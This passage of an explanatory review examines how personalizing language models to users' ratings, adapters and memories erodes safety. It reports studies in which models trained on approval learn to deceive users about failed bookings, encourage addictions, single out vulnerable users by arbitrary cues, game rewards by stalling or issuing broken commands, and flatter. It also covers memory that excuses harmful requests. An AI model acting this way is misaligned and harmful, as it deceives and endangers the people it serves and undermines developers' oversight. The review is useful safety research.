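To measure the tax, Dong and colleagues retrained a reward model, already trained for safety and reasoning, on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench. This benchmark measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer known to be better in a pair. In most of the safety pairs, the better answer refuses a harmful request, and in the rest it answers a harmless request that sounds dangerous. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly for the three methods they tested this way.

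| Reward model | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning | Personal-LLM: safety | Personal-LLM: reasoning | TL;DR: safety | TL;DR: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 92 | 84 | 92 | 84 | 92 | 84 |
| Single-user models | 82 | 77 | 88 | 83 | 93 | 84 |
| Pooled model | 70 | 58 | 83 | 75 | 87 | 83 |
| User-ID model | 70 | 54 | 83 | 75 | 93 | 83 |

Dong and colleagues report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, and conclude that optimizing for individual preferences can damage basic abilities. But their single-user models lost at most 10 points on safety. The user-ID model lost 22 points, as did the pooled model, which isn't personalized at all.

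The pooled model serves as a control because it learned from the same data without distinguishing between users. It lost more safety than the single-user models on all three datasets. Most of the safety loss in this experiment therefore seems to come from retraining a reward model on this kind of data, and giving each user a separate model reduced it. On P-SOUPS, the pooled and user-ID models lost the most safety while predicting preferences no better than chance. Contradictory labels are a likely reason, because a model trained on opposite answers to the same question mostly learns noise. Unlike a single synthetic user, real people contradict themselves, so a model fitted to a real person might lose more safety than these single-user models did.

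Dong and colleagues also argue that the tax is larger where users disagree more, but three datasets are too few to establish this. Single-user models had almost no tax on TL;DR, even though strong disagreement is more common there than in Personal-LLM. TL;DR also differs because it covers only summaries and uses human annotators, and either difference could explain the result.

The experiment has other limits. The personalized reward model, which predicted preferences best, has no RewardBench score. The single-user models in the safety test predicted only 66% of choices on P-SOUPS, against 80% in the main comparison, so a closer fit might affect safety differently. The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Because the safety score combines two kinds of pairs, a drop could mean that the reward model now favors harmful answers or penalizes harmless ones.

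### From a worse reward model to a more harmful assistant

A reward model only scores answers, so several things must happen before its mistakes harm anyone. The provider must train a policy on the scores or use them to choose between answers. That training must include harmful requests, or training on ordinary requests must change how the policy responds to harmful ones. The policy must also sometimes produce a harmful answer, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the policy generates. Finally, there must be no separate safety reward or filter to prevent the harm.

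The size of the mistake matters too. With β at 0.1, a model that used to comply once in 1,000 attempts will comply half the time if the reward favors compliance by about 0.7 points. With β at 0.5, the same change takes about 3.5 points. RewardBench records which answer scores higher but not by how much, so a developer can't tell from a 10-point drop in accuracy whether the policy would comply that often.

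Reward models' benchmark scores are a weak guide to how the policies trained on them behave, even for the qualities the benchmarks are meant to measure. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ranked six reward models by their accuracy on benchmarks of personal preference. They then used each one to train a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and ranked the resulting policies by how well their answers met criteria specific to each user. The correlation between the benchmark ranking and the policy ranking was 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks and 0.37 for the new one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only six models, a correlation as high as 0.37 often comes up by chance, though Ma and colleagues describe it as strong.

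Dong and colleagues did not test safety, where the link could be stronger or weaker. Their result is best read as a reason to test the policies, since it gives no estimate of how many harmful answers the policies would produce.

### Ninety-five models from one

No 2026 study appears to measure harmful responses across many per-user adapters. The closest substitute is *Beware of Your Po!*, in which Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately for 95 fictional and historical characters. The original model refused 98.5% of the harmful requests in a standard set of 520, while the 95 fine-tuned models refused 74.8% on average.

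The models behind this average differed greatly. The model trained to speak as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in a series of horror films, refused 23.5% of the requests, and the one for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine model 94.0%. All of these models had the same starting point and training procedure, and differed only in their training examples.

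Few users resemble a villain like Freddy Krueger, so adapters for real users would probably vary less. Some of a villain's dialogue is also abusive, so it isn't quite benign fine-tuning data. A low refusal rate overstates the danger if the model stays in character but gives no usable instructions. Still, the experiment shows that a provider can't assume adapters made in the same way are equally safe. If safety depends this much on the training examples, a few users could have models that hardly refuse anything, even if the average over a sample of users is acceptable.

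### Why a KL penalty is no guarantee

The seemingly obvious protection, a KL penalty toward the safety-trained model, covers only the requests in the training data. If a user's history consists of questions about gardening, recipes and her grandchildren's homework, two models that answer all of these identically receive the same penalty, even if only one of them refuses to explain how to poison somebody.

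A few harmful requests in the data would not help much, because the penalty is an average. If the original model answers a request harmfully 0.1% of the time and the new one does so 96% of the time, the divergence on that request is about 6.5, counting only the choice between refusing and complying. That is very large, but if the request is one in 10,000, it adds only 0.00065 to the average. With β at 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.000065 points. Training would still favor any change to the weights that made Ruth's ordinary answers even slightly more pleasing.

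A penalty on harmless data can still help. The model uses the same weights for every request, so holding its behavior still on some requests tends to hold it still on others. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning for ten of their roles cut the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests from 95% to 73%. Adding a KL penalty on a random part of the role-play data kept the rate at 83%, preventing a little under half of the loss.

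They got better results by applying the penalty only to training examples to which the model assigned a higher probability when instructed to be unsafe than when given the character's profile. The models then refused 87% of harmful requests. That is a useful improvement, but they still answered 13%, compared with 5% before the role-play training.

### Repeated updates from one user

Deployed personalization would involve a long series of updates. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, provide the best evidence that a model can go on adapting to one person without losing what it learned earlier. Their method learns from whatever the user writes next, so it needs no ratings and no separate reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method adds the complaint to the model's input and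 recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer. Every token then gets a score:

A = log [probability given the complaint / probability without it]

Tokens that the complaint makes less likely, in this example the unwanted words after "yes", get negative scores, and training makes the model produce them less often. When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the scores are close to zero and the model barely changes.

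In the longest experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 interactions with a user simulated by Claude Haiku 4.5. The user introduced a new preference every 500 interactions. The three preferences were no emojis, no filler praise such as "Good question", and direct answers with little formatting. The model learned each one and kept following the earlier ones. In a separate run, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions.

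The personalization runs did not measure safety. They included no test with harmful requests, and the judge was told to consider only style and ignore factual correctness. The paper does report that Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% on TruthfulQA, an honesty-related benchmark, before training and 36.5% after. But that model had learned from 14,000 conversations pooled from many people, so the result is about shared feedback, not personalization. The preference against filler praise is also only loosely related to sycophancy, because a model can stop saying "Good question" and still agree with a false claim.

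Keeping a preference for plain text also doesn't show that a model would keep its refusals. The three preferences were compatible, so the later feedback didn't conflict with what the model had already learned. When a simulated user in another run switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. The method also has no fixed target, because it trains the model toward the answers it would give after reading the user's reply, and those answers change as the model changes.

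The method provides a partial safeguard. A complaint about a refusal can change the weights only to the extent that it would have changed the model's answer in the same conversation, so a model that keeps refusing despite the complaint should learn little from it. Many small changes could still add up. Kleine Buening and colleagues themselves warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

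Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, found much less stability with a more conventional method. They trained one LoRA adapter in three stages of 500 examples each, on classifying central-bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. The tasks stood in for a user's changing needs, and no data came from actual users. The three models each had about 1 billion weights or fewer, small enough to run on a laptop.

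On a fixed set of prompts never used for training, the KL divergence between Google's Gemma 3 1B and its original version was 3.0 after the first stage, 3.7 after the second and 8.0 after the third. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B and Llama 3.2 1B, it stayed below 0.7 for two stages, then jumped to 3.3 and 3.8 respectively. Nothing in this training penalized divergence, but the results show that a low-rank adapter can strongly change a model's behavior on requests outside its training data.

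Training on arithmetic caused the largest jump in every model, whether it came first or last. It also made all three models worse at arithmetic. The examples contained only final answers, so they probably taught the models to skip the working.

Paula and colleagues did not test safety either, although TRACE, the benchmark they took their tasks from, includes a way to test it. The divergence they measured covers only the first token of each answer, and much of it may come from the models now starting answers with a bare number or letter. Refusals also tend to begin in the first few words, so the drift is a good reason to test them, but it isn't evidence that the models have stopped refusing.

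### Too little data from each person

Most users will never supply 500 examples. In one recent experiment using PRISM, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, the 1,287 users had an average of six conversations each. With so few choices, a reward model can easily learn coincidences instead of the user's preferences. Suppose Ruth makes six choices, and the answers differ in 1,000 yes-or-no ways that she doesn't care about, such as whether they contain a semicolon. About 31 of these differences will line up with all six choices by chance. A reward model that learns them is overfitting, which means fitting patterns in the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

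Even the patterns that do reflect Ruth's taste can be ambiguous. If she always picks the short answer without warnings, her reward model might learn that short answers are better or that unhedged answers are better. Both rules fit her choices, but they conflict on harmful requests. The first would score a one-line refusal above two pages of instructions for making a poison, while the second would score the instructions higher. Her data doesn't determine which rule the model learns, because she has never compared answers to such a request.

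Training a policy on these scores makes the problem worse, because it also reinforces answers that score well only due to the reward model's errors. This is called reward hacking. A reward model fitted to six choices has more of these errors than one fitted to a million.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, a method meant to reduce overfitting. It scores a response as w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, where all users share the scoring functions φ₁ and φ₂, and one person's feedback adjusts only the weights w₁ and w₂. Training on other users selects starting values for these weights that adapt well after a few examples.

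On PRISM, this method predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, while a single model for everybody predicted 64.4%. A version that trained each user's weights independently reached 63.1%, which was worse than ignoring users' differences. For the 10% of users whom the method served worst, accuracy was about 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that shortfall is probably due to chance. If the model were right 65% of the time for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the bottom tenth would still average about 37%.

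Cai and colleagues expect reward hacking to be worse with personal rewards because the feedback is limited and narrow. They did not train a policy, so this is untested. They also note that their method does not enforce safety constraints.

Sparse data causes trouble for DPO as well. Users rarely rank answers, so some methods invent the rankings. The model writes several answers, and the method labels the one with the highest implicit reward (the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference model) as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, describe how this can fail. The training objective keeps improving while the answers suit the user less and less, which they call personalization divergence. They derive an approximation for the first training step:

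change in true quality ≈ constant × (quality of the preferred answer − quality of the rejected one)

The first training step on a pair of answers helps only if the answer labeled as preferred is better. Likewise, if the preferred answer is less safe, the step should make the model less safe. If both answers are harmless, the step has roughly no effect on the safety of answers to that request. However, this approximation ignores how training on one request affects answers to others.

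Some evidence suggests that personal scorers are more robust than this implies. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, the small personal scorer that chose among finished answers did better on all nine datasets when it had more answers to choose from, up to the maximum of 64, though on four of them the gains leveled off at 16 to 32. Some general-purpose reward models got worse on short texts as the number of answers grew, a pattern consistent with reward hacking. However, the paper measured success by overlap with the user's own writing, so a harmful answer in the right style could have counted as an improvement. Choosing among 64 answers is also weak optimization compared with reinforcement learning, which can make a model routinely give an answer it almost never gave before.

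## What does a model learn when users' approval is the reward?

A provider can make up for the shortage of data from each person by pooling everyone's ratings and training one shared model on them. The shared model can still learn to treat Ruth differently from other users, because training optimizes the answer to each input, which includes earlier messages and any stored memories. If users whose memories mention loneliness approve of flattery and other users don't, the highest-scoring policy flatters the lonely users and is frank with the rest.

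In simulations, models trained on approval have learned to lie to users and encourage their addictions. The evidence from real products is milder and mostly concerns flattery.

### Training on single ratings

DPO needs two answers to the same request, but a chatbot user normally sees one answer and gives it a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or nothing. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), learns from such single ratings. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

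For each rated answer y to a request x, KTO computes r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which is positive if the model has become more likely than the reference model to give that answer. It compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models, and gives the answer a value v:

thumbs-up: v = σ(β(r − z₀))

thumbs-down: v = σ(β(z₀ − r))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training raises the average v. Suppose an approved answer becomes ten times as likely, so that r is 2.3. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at zero, v rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If the increase came from a change that affects all the model's answers, z₀ rises too and cancels some of the gain. The model therefore has to learn what specifically earned the approval. This helps it learn that a user prefers short answers, but it plausibly also favors changes that affect only the users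 who approve of them.

KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test it still did so after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the positive examples, which makes it suitable for the lopsided ratings that real products collect.

### Approval for bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) applied KTO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these conversations and used the updated model in the next round, repeating this until the ratings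 stopped rising.

They used four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in total.

| Setting | Situation | What earns approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes an urge to drink, gamble, steal or become violent | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Bookings | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
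| Advice on actions | The user is unsure about something risky, such as smoking | Advice that leads the user to try it, since the user then has a good experience | To play down the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model gave few harmful answers outside the advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In a version of the therapy setting where half the users approved of encouragement, all of the model's answers to those users on the most dangerous topics became harmful. One simulated user, a pharmacist, wanted to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to hide the theft.

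The original model would rarely have given the pharmacist this answer, so a single round would probably not have taught it to. But over repeated rounds, slightly less cautious answers get slightly better ratings, and each new round starts from a model that gives them more often.

### Finding the vulnerable 2%

Most people with an addiction would probably not thank a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which only some users approved of harmful encouragement. Each user came with a memory text. The susceptible users' texts implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' texts implied that they made their own decisions.

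Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of susceptible users shrank. In one demonstration, a model trained with 10% susceptible users responded to two versions of the same man, who was three days off methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job. When he was described as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small hit. When he was described as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him about the dangers of relapse.

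If 2% of users are susceptible and the model has no cue to identify them, encouraging everybody raises total approval only if the gain from each susceptible user is more than 49 times the loss from each of the others. With a reliable cue, the model can encourage only the susceptible users and avoid that loss.

The cue that a user is susceptible can be almost anything. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the memory text differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the red group faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first.

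The model didn't need memory either, because it could pick out susceptible users from the wording of their messages, though it needed a second turn when the difference was subtle. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart by their replies and often got it wrong. In that setting, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

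So a shared model could harm Ruth because of other people's ratings. If retired people tend to approve of reassurance about skipped medication, the words "retired nurse" in the model's stored memory of her could make it more reassuring, even if she has never approved of such an answer. An adapter trained only on her ratings wouldn't have this problem, but if she did reward bad advice, there would be no other users' ratings to counteract hers. Williams and colleagues say in a footnote that they expect per-user adapters to make the effects worse, but they did not test this.

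### Why safety data, filters and standard tests did so little

The researchers mixed two public safety datasets into every round of training, but this reduced the harmful behavior only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. A likely reason is that the two kinds of data hardly conflict. A model can refuse the harmful requests in a safety dataset and still encourage a gullible gambler, because nothing in the dataset resembles that gambler.

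They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

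Filtering failed differently in the booking setting, where the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to discourage people from traveling, for example by bringing up the weather. Travelers might never notice this, whereas they would soon have discovered a false claim about a booking. The judge mostly didn't filter out the discouragement, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

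Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests, one of which checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. They also measured how often the model completed sentences with toxic language. Models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored the same as the original model, and models trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from it. The tests don't include the situations that trigger the learned behavior, such as a lonely patient or a failed booking. Adding safety data sometimes improved the scores but left most of the harm in the therapy setting, so a better score didn't mean the model was safer for the people at risk.

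The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular cue is present. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but this one came from ordinary training on ratings. Reading the model's reasoning would not have reliably revealed it. When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasons first, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

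### How much depends on the simulation?

No real people took part, and some of the scenarios are contrived. The booking tool always fails, and the risky actions always turn out well enough to improve the user's mood. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not estimate how often it does. They also argue that it can emerge even if only a small minority of users rate this way.

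The second reply is weaker than it looks because it depends on how the training examples are chosen. The paper's pseudocode ranks all conversations together and keeps the top 6.25% as approved. If susceptible users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could supply almost a third of the approved examples. Nobody knows whether real ratings are this skewed, but they might be, since people who feel strongly may rate more often. There is also some separate evidence that small groups can have a large influence on a shared model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through the model's answers.

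The results may also depend on model size. Harmful behavior rose significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models too, but even the largest one tested, with 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards. A larger model's safety training might be harder to undo, or the model might be better at working out which users to target. The harmful behavior is probably not specific to KTO, since an earlier method that imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

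Later simulations found the same tendency in milder forms. In *RLHS* (2025), training on immediate satisfaction made simulated customers happier but the advice less useful. Models learned, for example, to claim falsely that a product had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. The problem largely went away when customers gave their ratings after seeing how their choices turned out. This would work better for bookings and purchases than for therapy, where the consequences may take years to appear.

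El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained adapters for two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The trained models produced more harmful content than the originals in 18 of 20 comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose by 189%, but only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Disinformation in the other model's posts fell. Real people preferred the trained model's sales text in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gains in approval were not purely an artifact of the simulation.

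### What real ratings reward

The best evidence on real users comes from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the user might come away with false beliefs, or let the AI make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

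The details support a central assumption of the 2024 simulations, that people approve of harm they can't see. Approval was above average even when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, but well below average when users regretted sending a message the AI wrote for them or otherwise acting on its advice. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and there is no way to know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations are also not typical users.

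Sharma and colleagues then tested whether an ordinary reward model would correct for this. They took one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. The share of disempowering answers barely changed. This reward model did not increase the harm, as raw user ratings might, but it wouldn't have counteracted those ratings either.

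Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model agree with false claims more often. Let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with the user's false claim. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, m₀ the same average over its correcting answers, and Z the average over all answers. For the best policy under the KL-penalized objective,

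change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the reference model agrees 10% of the time, β is 0.5, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections, agreement rises to 45%. With the same β and scores, agreement that starts at 0.1% rises to only 0.7%. Rewarding approval is therefore most dangerous on questions where the model already agreed sometimes and corrected the user at other times, which include most questions about a user's relationships or plans.

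To see how often rewards favor agreement, researchers used publicly available reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to factual questions on which the user had made a mistake or doubted a first answer. The agreeing answers got higher average scores on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. A reward can therefore favor corrections on most questions and still teach a model to give in to users on a large minority.

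Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Sharma and others that people tend to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Users' own ratings may favor such answers more than paid raters' do, because a paid rater judges an answer to somebody else's question, while Ruth judges answers to her own and may share the mistake in it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained on users' ratings are more sycophantic as a result, but they have not tested this. As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 10%. This requires reliably detecting agreement with false claims, which is hard when a user only hints at a belief.

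Approval can work better where users soon find out whether an answer was good. The coding tool Cursor has trained its shared model, Composer, on users' reactions and released new versions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept the model's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to game the reward. It deliberately issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system threw out those examples instead of penalizing them, and it put off risky edits by asking needless questions. Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the reward. They argue that real users are hard to fool because they are trying to get things done. That is reasonable for code, which either runs or doesn't, but much less convincing when a user wants to hear that a business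 idea is brilliant.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind followed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

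OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the primary reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It also reports that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

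This can happen even when the primary reward has no fault. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward scores an honest answer two points above a flattering one, while the ratings reward scores the flattering answer three points higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward, the honest answer scores one point higher overall, but with the weight split evenly, the flattering answer scores half a point higher. The flattering answer comes out ahead once the ratings reward gets more than 40% of the weight. A developer who checks each reward separately would miss this. The same risk exists in any system that combines approval with safety rewards, including Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback.

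OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Its automated tests of behavior generally had good results, and users liked the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Their approval was weak evidence of safety because the training had rewarded the same kind of approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

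OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), however, three employees say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy before its release. Four employees say the version had stood out in A/B testing partly because users were more likely to come back every day.

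It is uncertain how much the ratings reward contributed to the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. OpenAI added the new reward only in the April update, so it can't explain the earlier flattery. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time.

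After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let such problems block a launch. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, flattered less and was better at recognizing users in distress. Some users found it cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

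The episode is good evidence that an approval reward can upset a balance between rewards that had seemed stable. It is not direct evidence about per-user training, because every user got the same update. OpenAI also described only flattery and harmful validation, and didn't report whether the model refused fewer dangerous requests. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, observed that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Personalization might well have spared the users who hated the flattery, but their complaints also led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. If each person had a separately trained model, those users would have trained the flattery out of their own models, and the people who enjoyed it would have kept theirs and had no reason to complain.

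## Can a user profile or memory weaken safety without any retraining?

Memory is a useful comparison for methods that train on a user's data because it doesn't change the model's weights. If the model refuses less often after reading a few lines about a user, those lines caused the change.

Memory can make models more harmful and less honest. In one benchmark, ordinary memories about hobbies and daily life roughly doubled the share of harmful requests that several models answered. In others, a short profile made models agree with more false claims, and a stored misconception made them give wrong answers to questions they had previously got right. Information about a user can also make advice safer, so the effect depends on what the memory contains and what the user asks for.

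### The same harmful requests, with and without memory

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *When Safety Routing Breaks*, built the benchmark PS-Bench to measure this in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. Its ten users come from LoCoMo, a public collection of long conversations about routines, work, hobbies and plans. A memory system stores notes on each user's conversations and adds three relevant notes to the model's input with each new request. The 750 harmful requests cover hate speech, self-harm, medical and financial wrongdoing, abuse, unethical behavior, sexual content and privacy. For comparison, the same model answered the same requests with the same instructions but no information about the user.

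The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully, averaged over the categories. An automatic judge labeled the answers, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160.

| Model | No memory | LDAgent | A-mem | Mem0 | MemOS | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
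| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 21.4 | 26.2 | 28.7 |

Memory raised the rate in all 25 combinations. Guo and colleagues report relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, but these figures depend heavily on each model's rate without memory. The 15.8% increase, for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, was 3.7 percentage points, and the 243.7% increase, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent, was 21.9 points. GPT-4o-mini looks robust mostly because it was the least safe model without memory. With Mem0, it and GPT-4o both answered about 27% of the requests.

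Mem0 caused the smallest loss of safety on four of the five models. Guo and colleagues think Mem0 does better because it stores more abstract notes, while A-mem and MemOS record detailed episodes. That may be right, but the model also matters, since A-mem was the safest system with GPT-4o and the least safe with Qwen3-8B.

The rate of harmful answers changed far more in some categories than in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of self-harm requests without memory and to between 20% and 40% with it. For GPT-4o, the rate on financial wrongdoing went from 5% to between 20% and 26%. The privacy rate changed less consistently, partly because the stored conversations contained no addresses or phone numbers to reveal. After the researchers added some, the privacy rate for GPT-4o with A-mem rose from 7.4% to 26.8%.

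Some of this may not be erosion. In one example from the privacy category, a user filling out a form asks the assistant to confirm the user's own address, which is a reasonable use of memory. In another request, the user asks whether they should sell sex, and a model could answer that responsibly without refusing. The judge was supposed to count only answers that accept a harmful premise and give usable details, but including such requests in the benchmark probably still overstates the loss somewhat. The self-harm results would be hard to explain this way.

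### Why an innocent memory can excuse a harmful request

Guo and colleagues call their explanation intent legitimation. A model has to infer why someone is asking, and a memory can supply an innocent reason. When a model had a memory that one of the users, Audrey, enjoys hiking, it interpreted a malicious request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. On a separate set of openly malicious requests, Audrey's memories raised the attack success rate from 1.4% to 5.8%. The memories were harmless, and no attacker had planted them. For Ruth, the words "retired nurse" could make a question about fatal doses look like professional curiosity.

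If this explanation is right, a memory should weaken safety most when its topic matches the request. The researchers tested this by writing conversations about irritability, depression, disease, money trouble or loneliness, with no harmful content, and adding them to the histories of users they suited. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the added theme, and stayed about level or fell in the others.

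Results in the appendix to Guo and colleagues' paper suggest that the amount of memory matters, although they conclude that only the match between memory and request does. For GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent, the rate was 25.1% with one memory, 28.1% with three and 31.2% with ten. This could still fit their conclusion, because more memories give more chances of a match. Adding a standing description of the user's personality to the three memories raised the rate to 33.6% with LDAgent and 35.4% with MemOS. This matters for commercial assistants, which often keep a profile as well as notes on particular conversations.

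The benchmark lacks an important control, an equal amount of friendly text with no personal facts in it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked how to modify a pottery kiln to melt identifying marks off metal. The model refused without memory, but with memory it called this an intense project and offered suggestions. The retrieved notes were about hiking, biking and camping, which had nothing to do with the request. Perhaps any warm, chatty context makes a refusal less likely, even if it contains no personal facts.

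Memory was more dangerous when requests fit the user's life. The researchers generated 1,986 such requests from the users' histories, including the one about the kiln. Without memory, Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers to 11.4% of them, about the same as for the ordinary requests. With memory, the rate was 25.4%, averaged over three memory systems. For Deborah, who had lost several people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally, it rose from 15.8% to 37.1%. For Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routines, it rose from 6.6% to 13.9%. Guo and colleagues infer that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk. But the rate more than doubled for both users, and each had a different set of requests, so a study of ten users can't establish whether that is true.

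The researchers also recorded Qwen3-8B's internal activations for known malicious and harmless requests, and found the direction in which the two groups differed most. Harmful requests without memories fell near the malicious end, and attaching memories moved them toward the harmless end. This is what intent legitimation predicts, but adding almost any ordinary text to a malicious request might have the same effect. A stronger test would be to push the activations back toward the malicious end and check whether the model refuses again.

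#### A warning before the answer

The paper's remedy, called detection and reflection, leaves the memories in place. Before the model answers, the system uses a separate prompt to identify any retrieved memories that might make the request seem more acceptable. If it finds any, it writes a two- to four-sentence reminder that the model should not use personal information to excuse an unsafe request. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o-mini's answers that were harmful. Without memory, the rate was 23.1%.

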